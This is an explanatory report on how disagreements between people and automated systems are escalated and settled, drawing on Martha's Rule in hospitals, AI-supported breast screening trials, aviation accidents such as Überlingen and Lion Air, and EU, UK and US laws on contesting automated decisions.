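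The department describes the transfers as potentially life-saving, which fits some better than others. Of the 574 up to March, 200 were to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, and 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward. The "other changes" include 57 patients whose care moved to an end-of-life pathway, which may have been the right decision and a relief to the family but was not meant to save the patient's life.

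### What the counts leave open

These figures are counts of calls, with no comparison group. A patient whose treatment changed after a call might have received the same treatment an hour later without one. The counts also exclude patients who deteriorated without anyone calling.

In 2,255 of the deterioration calls, staff had recorded an early warning score beforehand, and in 81% of these the score would not have triggered escalation. Of those patients, 69% then had a transfer or another change in treatment. The 81% figure does not measure how often scores such as NEWS2 miss deteriorating patients. If a high score brings a doctor promptly, the family has no reason to call, so the calls mostly concern patients with low scores. NHS England advises caution and does not present the data as a test of the rule against early warning scores.

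The other 19% of calls, 439 in all, may be more troubling because the score was already high enough to trigger escalation, yet somebody still called the helpline. Treatment changed after 82% of these calls. A doctor may already have been on the way in some cases, but in others escalation had probably stalled, as it did in MERIT.

Growth in the number of calls is also easy to misread. South West Londoner's *Martha’s Rule sees necessary changes to patients’ care growing since rollout* reports that calls leading to a change of care rose by 61% between July and November 2025, but this compares running totals since 2024, which can only go up. Monthly calls per reporting site rose from an average of 1.7 in September 2024 to 5.5 in March 2026, so the growth is not only due to more hospitals taking part. Families may have learned about the rule, hospitals may have extended it to more wards, or staff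 may be listening less. Fewer calls by staff could be good news if staff feel able to escalate without a helpline.

The rule depends on people knowing about it. In Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha's Rule* survey of 115 people in 2026, 43% had heard of it, and many confused it with the hospital's advice and complaints service. Relatives who are unsure of their English or used to deferring to doctors may be the least likely to call, even when the patient's need is just as great.

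The extra workload seems modest so far. Hospitals answered about three calls for each one that concerned acute deterioration, and 67 for each transfer to intensive care or high dependency. A pilot in emergency departments at seven trusts produced 69 calls in about half a year and needed no extra clinical staff, according to Healthcare Today. The emergency-department version is due everywhere by March 2028.

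We do not yet know whether Martha's Rule saves lives. *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), an independent evaluation, combined case studies in three hospital trusts with a public survey and a review of earlier evidence. These methods can help improve the procedure but cannot measure its effect on deaths. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* will compare deterioration, intensive care admissions and deaths across hospitals that run the rule in different ways. Every acute hospital is adopting the rule, so there will soon be none left to use as a control. Introducing it in stages, with hospitals starting in random order, would have cost little and shown whether it saves lives.

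### A third reader for mammograms

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If only one wants to recall the woman for more tests, a third radiologist or a panel decides, so nobody needs to be persuaded to speak up. This is arbitration in the sense used here. It happens thousands of times a year, and everyone involved has much the same information.

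AI can change which cases reach the arbiter. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the program's marks on suspicious areas. For the riskiest 1%, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, so the program in effect set the default outcome.

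The trial randomised almost 106,000 women between this arrangement and ordinary double reading. In the full screening results (Hernström and colleagues, 2025), screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Some of the additional cancers found would never have caused harm, so the latest results (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

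| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI-supported screening was not clearly worse, which was its aim. It used one AI program, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers, so a screening service with different equipment or less experienced readers would need its own test.

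Most women had a single reader, so there was no second person to disagree. Disagreement matters more where AI replaces one of the two readers, as in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. In that study, two radiologists and a program each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women, and a panel discussed every case that any of the three flagged. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) found that one radiologist plus the program would have detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

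A later analysis of the same study compared the panel's decisions by who had raised the flag. The panel recalled about 4.6% of the women whom only the program had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of the first group and 3.4% of the second had cancer. For every 1,000 flags, that is about 10 cancers from 46 recalls for the program and 5 cancers from 142 recalls for a lone radiologist.

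The panel therefore seems to have trusted its colleagues too much, the program too little, or both. About 97% of its recalls based only on a radiologist's opinion were false alarms, although a high rate of false alarms is normal in screening because a missed cancer is much worse than an extra test. It is harder to tell how often the panel was wrong to dismiss the program, because women who were not recalled had no further tests. Some of their cancers appear only years later, and someone must then check the original scan to see whether the tumour was already visible where the program had marked it.

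In PRAIM, a large German study, radiologists who had judged a mammogram normal received an alert if the program classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 3,959 alerts, and 204 of the women in those accepted cases turned out to have cancer (Eisemann et al., 2025). Here too, the figures don't show how many cancers were among the 2,882 alerts that radiologists rejected.

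People can also trust the program too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. These readers worked individually and saw the suggestion first, whereas the Swedish panel chose between opinions. An arbiter's bias may therefore depend on how the disagreement is presented to them, and a programme could test this by not telling the panel who raised each flag.

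### What could carry over to automated decisions

An insurer could easily copy the graded response of NEWS2 instead of using a single escalation threshold. For scores in a middle band, the system would collect a missing document and score the request again within a day. Only the worst scores would go to the most senior reviewers. A rule like NEWS2's for a single abnormal measurement would also help, since high overall confidence can hide one alarming fact, such as that a patient lives alone and cannot stand.

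Software also makes it easier to count the failures that MERIT's researchers had to find in patient notes, because a log can record every case that met a trigger and whether anyone responded. At the California hospitals, the program started the escalation itself, and a nurse filtered the alerts.

Martha's Rule lets the affected person demand a review while the decision can still change, which the agent protocols from 2026 mostly did not. The caller does not have to prove anything or know which measurement is wrong. An agency could open a similar line to people whose benefits are about to stop. It would have to expect most calls to concern something else, often poor communication, and decide beforehand who handles those.

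Organisations could adopt mammography's separate first readings and its follow-up of patients. Anna Weiss's insurer would learn more about its arbiter, Mark Hale, if it traced what happened to the patients he refused, as breast screening services trace interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Otherwise it knows only how often he agreed with each program.

Other parts of these procedures depend on a team at the bedside. A rapid response team examines the patient, gets new blood results within the hour, and can start treatment before anyone has settled whether the earlier decision was right. Someone who reviews a refused claim usually has the same file as the first decision maker, so a quick review may repeat the first mistake. New evidence also keeps coming from the patient's condition. Joan Price's score rises even if no one believes her daughter, but an office that wrongly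 stops a family's housing benefit gets no such signal. Ward staff and the response team also generally want the same outcome for the patient. This is less certain when the reviewer works for a health insurer that saves money by refusing care.

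## Escalation in aviation: accident investigations and flight data

Hospitals borrowed the two-challenge rule from aviation, where a disagreement in the cockpit may have to end within a minute. Pilots can't stop the aircraft while someone more senior reviews it, so aviation relies heavily on precedence rules. Much of what we know about how those rules fail comes from investigators who reconstruct accidents from flight recorders. Radar data add a count of ordinary cases, which accident reports lack.

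### When the captain is wrong

The pilot in command, usually the captain, has final authority over the aircraft. The captain can therefore settle any dispute in the cockpit, but the captain's mistakes stand unless someone persuades the captain to correct them.

Crew members can find it hard to escalate a concern to their captain. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off in fog while a Pan Am jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain answered emphatically that it was, and nobody objected again. The collision killed 583 people. A year later, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour because of a problem with the landing gear. The captain's two colleagues mentioned the fuel but did not make clear how urgent the fuel shortage was. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten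 people.

In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which crews had made mistakes. The captain had been flying the plane in more than 80% of them. Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so one would expect about half. The difference is probably because captains correct first officers more readily than first officers correct captains, although captains may also choose to fly in the most difficult conditions.

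The two-challenge rule sets out what the junior pilot should say and when to take control. Flying's *The Human Factor* describes its use on an approach to landing. If the aircraft sinks below the correct path, the pilot who is not flying says, "Half-dot low and increasing." The other pilot should answer "Correcting" and do so. If two such callouts bring no proper response, the pilot who made them takes control. According to the article, the rule followed accidents, as well as research in which about 25% of copilots let an incapacitated captain continue a dangerous approach when the incapacitation was not obvious.

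In the terms used for automated systems, this rule is an escalation path with an unusual default: if the captain does not respond, control passes to the first officer instead of staying with the captain. A US Army manual, quoted in KevinMD (2013), describes the transfer as automatic. In the medical version, the challenger instead goes to a supervisor and up the chain of command, according to AHRQ's *Tool*, guidance from a US health agency, but a first officer in flight has nobody to call who could take over the controls.

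The rule is unclear when the captain answers but does not change course. In 2011, a First Air Boeing 737 hit a hill near Resolute Bay in northern Canada, killing 12 of the 15 people on board. The first officer had warned the captain that they were off course. *The company’s two-communication rule in the FOM*, a post on a pilots' forum, reproduces an analysis of why he did not take over. He probably did not think the captain was incapacitated, so the rule did not seem to apply, and the airline had no other guidance on how far to let the aircraft stray.

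The Flight Safety Foundation (1988) had already criticised a version of the rule under which the copilot only had to "be prepared to assume command". A hesitant copilot could satisfy it by asking more questions. An advisory committee to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, later recommended that airlines define in advance the permitted deviations, the callouts and the conditions under which the copilot should take over. The copilot could then check the flight path against these limits instead of judging the captain's state of mind.

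A number helps only if the first officer is watching it. In OPSGROUP's small, informal poll, *How many pilots can stick their hand up and say they’ve taken*, the most common reason respondents gave for not taking control was that the second pilot had also lost track of the situation, followed by difficulty in questioning a captain.

### Did crew training change behaviour?

After accidents like the one near Portland, airlines began to train crews to share information, divide tasks and question each other. This training became known as crew resource management, and the FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004) notes that US airlines must provide it.

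There is reasonable evidence that crew resource management training changes how crews behave in training, but much less that it prevents accidents. Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published evaluations. Participants generally liked the training and learned from it, and many behaved differently afterwards in simulators or on observed flights, but the reviewers could not establish an effect on safety. Airline accidents are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of flights, and the accident rate fell during years in which aircraft, navigation and warning systems also improved.

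Training has not completely solved the problem. According to SKYbrary's *SE199* (2022), an industry study of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost control of the aircraft found that crew resource management was often ineffective. This is weak evidence against the training because the sample would exclude flights on which it worked.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the final minutes to the second.

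Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens and trying to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his radar display and shut down the main telephone lines. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe received a warning from his own system and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

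Each aircraft also had a collision-avoidance unit, TCAS, which first warns the crew about nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Both units worked properly that night.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
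| 36 | Advisory to climb, just as the pilot starts to descend | Advisory to descend, which the pilot follows |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | Advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | Advisory to climb faster | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

An instructor, the airline's chief pilot, commanded the Tupolev and supervised the pilot at the controls. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. When the advisory came, the copilot pointed out that it was to "climb". The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," referring to the controller. The controller's second call cut off their discussion and gave the wrong position for the Boeing, so the instructor searched the sky on the wrong side. Eight seconds before the collision, the copilot again pointed out the instruction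 to climb.

He had therefore made two challenges, but he had no controls in front of him. The instructor was plainly not incapacitated, since he had heard the objection and had a reason for rejecting it.

The controller did not know about either advisory. The units did not transmit them to the ground, so he depended on the crews to report them by radio. The Boeing's pilots could not report theirs at first because he was talking to the Tupolev. When they reported it, 23 seconds after receiving it, another message partly drowned them out. The controller believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

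### What the manuals told the crew

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for choosing between the controller and the unit. Their flight manual described following the controller's instructions as among the most important ways to avoid a collision, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide to the unit called it a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots not to delay their response to an advisory.

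International guidance was no better. The operating procedures of ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. Another ICAO document clearly warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning was among technical specifications. A European leaflet said that the advisory should prevail, but it was not legally binding on either airline.

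The controller began speaking seven seconds before the advisory, and the pilots had already started down when they heard "climb". The BFU assumes that they would have followed the advisory if he had not given an instruction first. They also had little practice with the unit, since none of them had trained with it in a simulator.

Three months after the collision, the investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories even when a controller gives a contrary instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. According to MiGFlug's article *Überlingen*, ICAO amended its rules in November 2003 so that an advisory takes precedence.

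This leaves the choice to the pilots, who receive both the advisory and the controller's instruction. ICAO's procedures had already required controllers not to interfere with an aircraft that was following an advisory, but controllers can comply only if they know about the advisory.

### The earlier near miss in Japan

The same conflict had almost killed 677 people 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing towards the path of a DC-10 from the same airline near Yaizu. According to the report by Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, a trainee controller confused the two aircraft and told the 747 to descend. A later instruction went to a flight number that did not exist.

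ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) reports that the 747's unit then advised a climb and the DC-10's unit advised a descent. The 747's captain could see the DC-10's contrail and thought that descending, as the controller had instructed, would take him clear. He also assumed that the controller had taken the DC-10 into account, so he descended, as did the DC-10.

About 36 seconds after the first advisories, the 747 passed about 130 feet below the DC-10. Fullbrook (2002) puts the gap at 10 metres (about 33 feet). The pilots' last-second manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. If the 747 had followed its advisory, it would have been at 37,800 feet at that moment, more than 2,000 feet higher than it was.

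The captain had reasons for his decision: good visibility, a direct view of the other aircraft and an instruction from a controller with radar. But the investigators concluded that pilots can't accurately judge another aircraft's movement at such speeds and heights until that aircraft is very close. The captain also could not see the DC-10's advisory, which was about to send it in the same direction as his own aircraft.

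Japan's investigators asked ICAO for clearer rules on following advisories, but they published their final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. The investigation needed time because it covered two crews, several controllers and the regulations of several countries, but a temporary instruction to follow the advisory would have required much less analysis than a finished report.

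### How two units agree without a controller

A collision-avoidance unit sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates distance from the time a reply takes and reads the altitude from the reply itself. Every second, the unit recalculates the time until the aircraft are closest. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic warning when that time falls below 48 seconds and an advisory when it falls below 35 seconds, if the expected vertical gap is too small.

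Each TCAS unit chooses to climb or descend based on which would put more vertical distance between the aircraft, and prefers manoeuvres in which they do not cross each other's altitude. At Überlingen, the Tupolev was about 50 feet higher than the Boeing, which was enough for its unit to tell it to climb.

The first unit to select a direction sends its selection to the other. If one unit selects "climb", for example, its message bars the other aircraft from passing above, so the other unit selects "descend". A problem arises only if both units select the same direction before either has received the other's message. In that case, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique identification number, reverses its selection. The Boeing had the higher address (894012, against 154F38 for the Tupolev, in hexadecimal), so if both units had selected "descend" simultaneously,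 the Boeing's would have switched to "climb".

This tie-break doesn't take into account which aircraft is better placed to climb. Either answer is safe as long as the two aircraft do different things. It would be dangerous for both units to apply the same sensible logic and reach the same answer.

The procedure is a good counterexample to the view that a person must always arbitrate when machines disagree. The controller at Zurich needed almost eight seconds to speak his first instruction, about a fifth of the time that remained. He knew less than the units did about what each aircraft was about to do. He intervened as human arbitration would require, and his instruction turned two compatible instructions into a conflict.

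People chose the rule in advance, with time to test it, and pilots may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. The method doesn't suit every dispute. It works here because the two units serve the same purpose and their owners don't care which aircraft climbs. Anna Weiss cares very much whether her insurer pays, so it would be unreasonable to let the program with the lower serial number decide her claim.

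The coordination also assumes that pilots follow the advisories. The type of unit on both aircraft could reverse an advisory if one crew went the wrong way, but only under strict conditions, because frequent changes would undermine pilots' trust. For one, the aircraft had to be already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same rate and stayed too close in altitude for a reversal. Europe now requires a later version that can reverse advisories in such cases.

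### How often pilots follow the advisories

Pilots may not follow advisories even when a rule gives those advisories precedence. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analyzed a year of radar recordings, made before mid-2020, from the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,084 encounters in which at least one aircraft received an advisory, or about one encounter per 8,300 flight hours.

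They checked each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory and counted the responses in two ways. The first compared that speed directly with the required speed. The second allowed for a five-second reaction time and the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed.

| Response | Strict count | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
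| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Stronger than required | 5% | 4% |

The strict count records a third of pilots as moving in the wrong direction, but most of them did not do what the Tupolev's crew did. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically for an aircraft approaching its assigned altitude too fast. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute needs about nine seconds to level off if the pilot reacts after five seconds and changes vertical speed at the expected rate. It is still climbing slightly at eight seconds, so the strict count treats it as moving in the wrong direction.

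The more generous count is also concerning, especially for advisories to climb or descend, which most resemble those at Überlingen. Pilots followed only 85 of these 270 advisories (31%). They responded too weakly to another 104 and did not respond to 63, and in nine cases the aircraft went the opposite way.

How pilots respond to an advisory seems to affect how close the aircraft come. Among the closest encounters with a climb or descend advisory, the average vertical gap was about 460 feet in the seven cases where pilots followed the advisory and about 280 feet in the 26 where they did not respond. Both groups are small, and they may have differed in other ways.

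On the generous count, airline pilots followed 59% of advisories and pilots of business aircraft followed 40%. Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude too, although many people in aviation believe that pilots ignore advisories mainly at low altitude, where they can see the other aircraft more easily. The study did not investigate the pilots' reasons, which radar can't show.

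Fortune (2015) reported that an earlier Eurocontrol study found about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. None of those incidents led to an accident. The two studies used different methods, so the figures do not show whether compliance has improved or worsened.

Inadequate training may be part of the problem. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an advisory reported no training on TCAS in the previous five years. Airbus has developed an autopilot function that reduces reliance on the pilots' reactions. It flies the advisory itself while the pilots monitor it, so the aircraft follows the advisory unless they take over.

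### Lion Air: the crew against the software

The lesson of Überlingen, that pilots should follow the machine, would have been disastrous on Lion Air Flight 610. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

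The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose when it appeared to be dangerously high. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and the one it used on this flight was faulty. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* notes that Boeing had not told pilots about the program.

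The program moved the horizontal part of the tail, which pushed the nose down. The captain reversed this more than 20 times with a switch on his control column, but each correction only interrupted the program, which started again if the sensor still showed a high nose five seconds later. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker, and the aircraft dived.

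In effect, the aircraft's precedence rule let the pilot override the program each time it moved the tail, but did not prevent the program from moving it again. Two cockpit switches could have stopped this by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing expected pilots to use them because they were the remedy for a known fault in which the tail keeps moving without a command. But here the movement stopped and started, several other warnings were active, and the crew did not know that the program existed.

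In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew who had received information about MCAS after the first accident used the switches to cut the power during a similar failure, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Any procedure for overruling an automated system therefore has to work in the conditions that the system's error has created.

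The software was one of several causes of the Lion Air accident. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including poor cockpit coordination and faulty maintenance, according to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019). With better training or repairs, the flight might have landed safely. But a design that requires a crew to diagnose a program they don't know about within minutes leaves little room for ordinary mistakes.

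Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* also reports. If the sensors disagree too much, MCAS stays off, much as the A310's flap control disconnected when its two programs disagreed. The new version also activates only once for each event, so the pilot's correction lasts.

When a person and an automated system disagree, the one with better information in the time available should prevail, and everyone involved needs to know the rule beforehand. A collision-avoidance unit should take precedence over a pilot because it has information about which way the other unit is directing its aircraft, and the pilot cannot get that information in time. MCAS had less information than the crew, who had a second sensor, other instruments and, in daylight, a view of the horizon. Neither accident supports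 a general rule about whether people or machines should prevail.

### Conflicts that nobody investigates

Investigators of the Überlingen collision recovered the Tupolev's collision-avoidance data from a damaged memory chip. The data included the altitudes of the Boeing, whose own unit had been destroyed. No record of Mark Hale's decision to refuse Weiss's stay is as detailed.

But even such a detailed investigation does not show how many first officers on other flights spoke up once and were listened to, or how many crews chose correctly between contradictory instructions.

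Knowing the outcome can also make the right choice look more obvious than it was. The Tupolev's crew received the controller's instruction first, and it addressed the actual danger and seemed to come from someone with complete information. The investigators dealt with the problem of hindsight partly by examining the manuals and staffing as well as the pilots' decisions.

Radar studies provide the missing count but do not record what crews said in the cockpit. A source that covered both would be more useful, such as interviews with a random sample of crews soon after an advisory, including those who handled it well. Near misses can also help, but they do not always receive a full investigation. The near miss over Yaizu counted as an accident only because people were injured and the cabin was damaged.

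The Lion Air aircraft had a near miss on its previous flight, when the same problem occurred and the crew switched off the motor and landed safely in Jakarta. Their report of the defects was incomplete, and mechanics did not fix the fault. The next crew took off without knowing that switching off the motor had worked.

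## What the law requires when a person contests an automated decision

A person who contests an automated decision usually has no detailed record of how it was made. The law mostly determines how much she can find out and whether anyone has to look at her case again.

Laws on automated decisions impose two duties. The first is oversight, which requires that somebody can monitor, overrule and stop a system while it operates. The second is reconsideration, which requires somebody to review an individual decision when the affected person asks. An organisation can fulfil the oversight duty without ever answering a complaint, and even if it answers every complaint, it may not notice that its system makes the same mistake in thousands of other cases.

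| Law | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Reconsideration | Applies since 2018 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | Applies since August 2026, but perhaps to no current system |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Reconsideration | Applies to online platforms since February 2024 |
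| EU: Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Both | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Reconsideration | Applies |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Reconsideration | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California: rules on automated decisions | Opt-out or appeal | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Oversight | Applies to federal departments |

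### Oversight while a system operates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

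Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since developers who knew of the risks in Wu and colleagues' survey were no more careful than the others.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, including employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The act will not cover systems already on the market when the rules start unless their design changes significantly, so an employer could buy a hiring program in 2027 and use it unchanged for years. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August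 2030.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not give the affected person a right to request anything, and Article 86 gives her only a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she can ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not require the organisation to reconsider the case.

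Article 86 was not postponed with Article 14, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the exemption for existing systems covers the whole act, and every system in use today was on the market before December 2027. A bank that receives a request under Article 86 this month could plausibly argue that the article does not apply to its system yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not mention Article 86, so it does not settle the question.

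Canada's federal government took a simpler approach in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Departments must assign each system one of four impact levels, based partly on how reversible the effects of its decisions are. Systems at the two lower levels may decide alone, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision, acting as a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Departments must also explain decisions and tell people about any existing way to challenge them. The directive does not create a new appeal, so if a programme has none, a person may have to ask a court for judicial review.

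### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that the article applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

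The court reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

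If the court had accepted that argument, OQ could not have obtained a full explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said that it made no decision, and lenders, who do decide, generally do not know how the agency calculated the score. The court therefore ruled that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

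Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling relies heavily on that finding. The judgment does not specify how strong the influence must be. If lenders refused 60% of applicants with low scores instead of nearly all, the score might no longer count as a decision. An agency's legal duties therefore depend partly on how its clients use its scores.

It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies within a single company. The judges were concerned about evasion in cases that involve an agency, a lender and an applicant. Anna Weiss's insurer runs its own program, so if she lived in the EU, the main question would be whether Mark Hale really made the decision. If he did not, the insurer would also have to comply with the rule that a fully automated decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest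 laid down in law. A contract is not enough.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed an amendment that AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes as a move away from the article's general ban. But a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

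The UK has already relaxed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* confirms that the act's data protection provisions are in force, but still describes people's rights under the older rule.

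### Involvement beforehand and intervention afterwards

When a significant decision is solely automated, UK law requires organisations to give people information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, warns organisations not to confuse human intervention with human involvement.

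Human involvement is a person's role in making the decision. If it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated, and these safeguards do not apply. Human intervention is a review that the affected person requests after a solely automated decision. Spot checks do not count as intervention because the affected person does not request them.

The legal effect of Hale's work therefore depends on when he does it. If he studies Weiss's file before the refusal, she has no right under these provisions to a later human review, whereas studying it afterwards at her request would provide the review she is entitled to.

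An organisation that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to add a human step, and the cheapest is a person who approves everything. A token human role does not legally avoid the safeguards, but Weiss would see only a letter with Hale's name on it. To show that he had merely clicked "refuse", she would need to know how long he spent on her file and how often he disagreed with the program, and the insurer holds those records.

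Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that employees made these decisions. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained their qualifications.

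That approach helps claimants because it counts missing evidence against the company, which is in a better position to provide it, but somebody still has to sue. The ICO's draft guidance may help before then. It advises organisations to record how each review was done and to monitor the outcomes, since the system may be faulty if reviewers regularly change contested decisions.

Hale may spend an hour carefully reviewing the file and still make a mistake, perhaps because the review started from the program's answer. Article 22 and its UK successor give Weiss no right to a second opinion in that case, although she may have one under other laws. Both provisions treat good human involvement as a substitute for an appeal.

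### Rules that apply even when a person decides

Colorado avoids this problem by looking at how much the software influenced the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, public benefits and similar matters. It applies if the software's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. Adding a human reviewer, even a careful one, does not exempt a lender from the act.

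After an unfavourable decision, the person can ask the company to correct inaccurate data and to provide "meaningful human review". Under the act's definition, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it, consider the relevant evidence available, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply default to that output.

This covers authority and information, but not time or independence. The employee who made the original decision could also review it, which the federal rule for employer health plans forbids. An applicant has the right to correct data such as a wrong income figure, but the act does not require the company to correct the score.

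The biggest qualification is that a company must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A lender might argue that reviewing the refusal of a loan worth about €200 costs more than the loan would earn. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The National Law Review warned that the rules might not be final until shortly before then. A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

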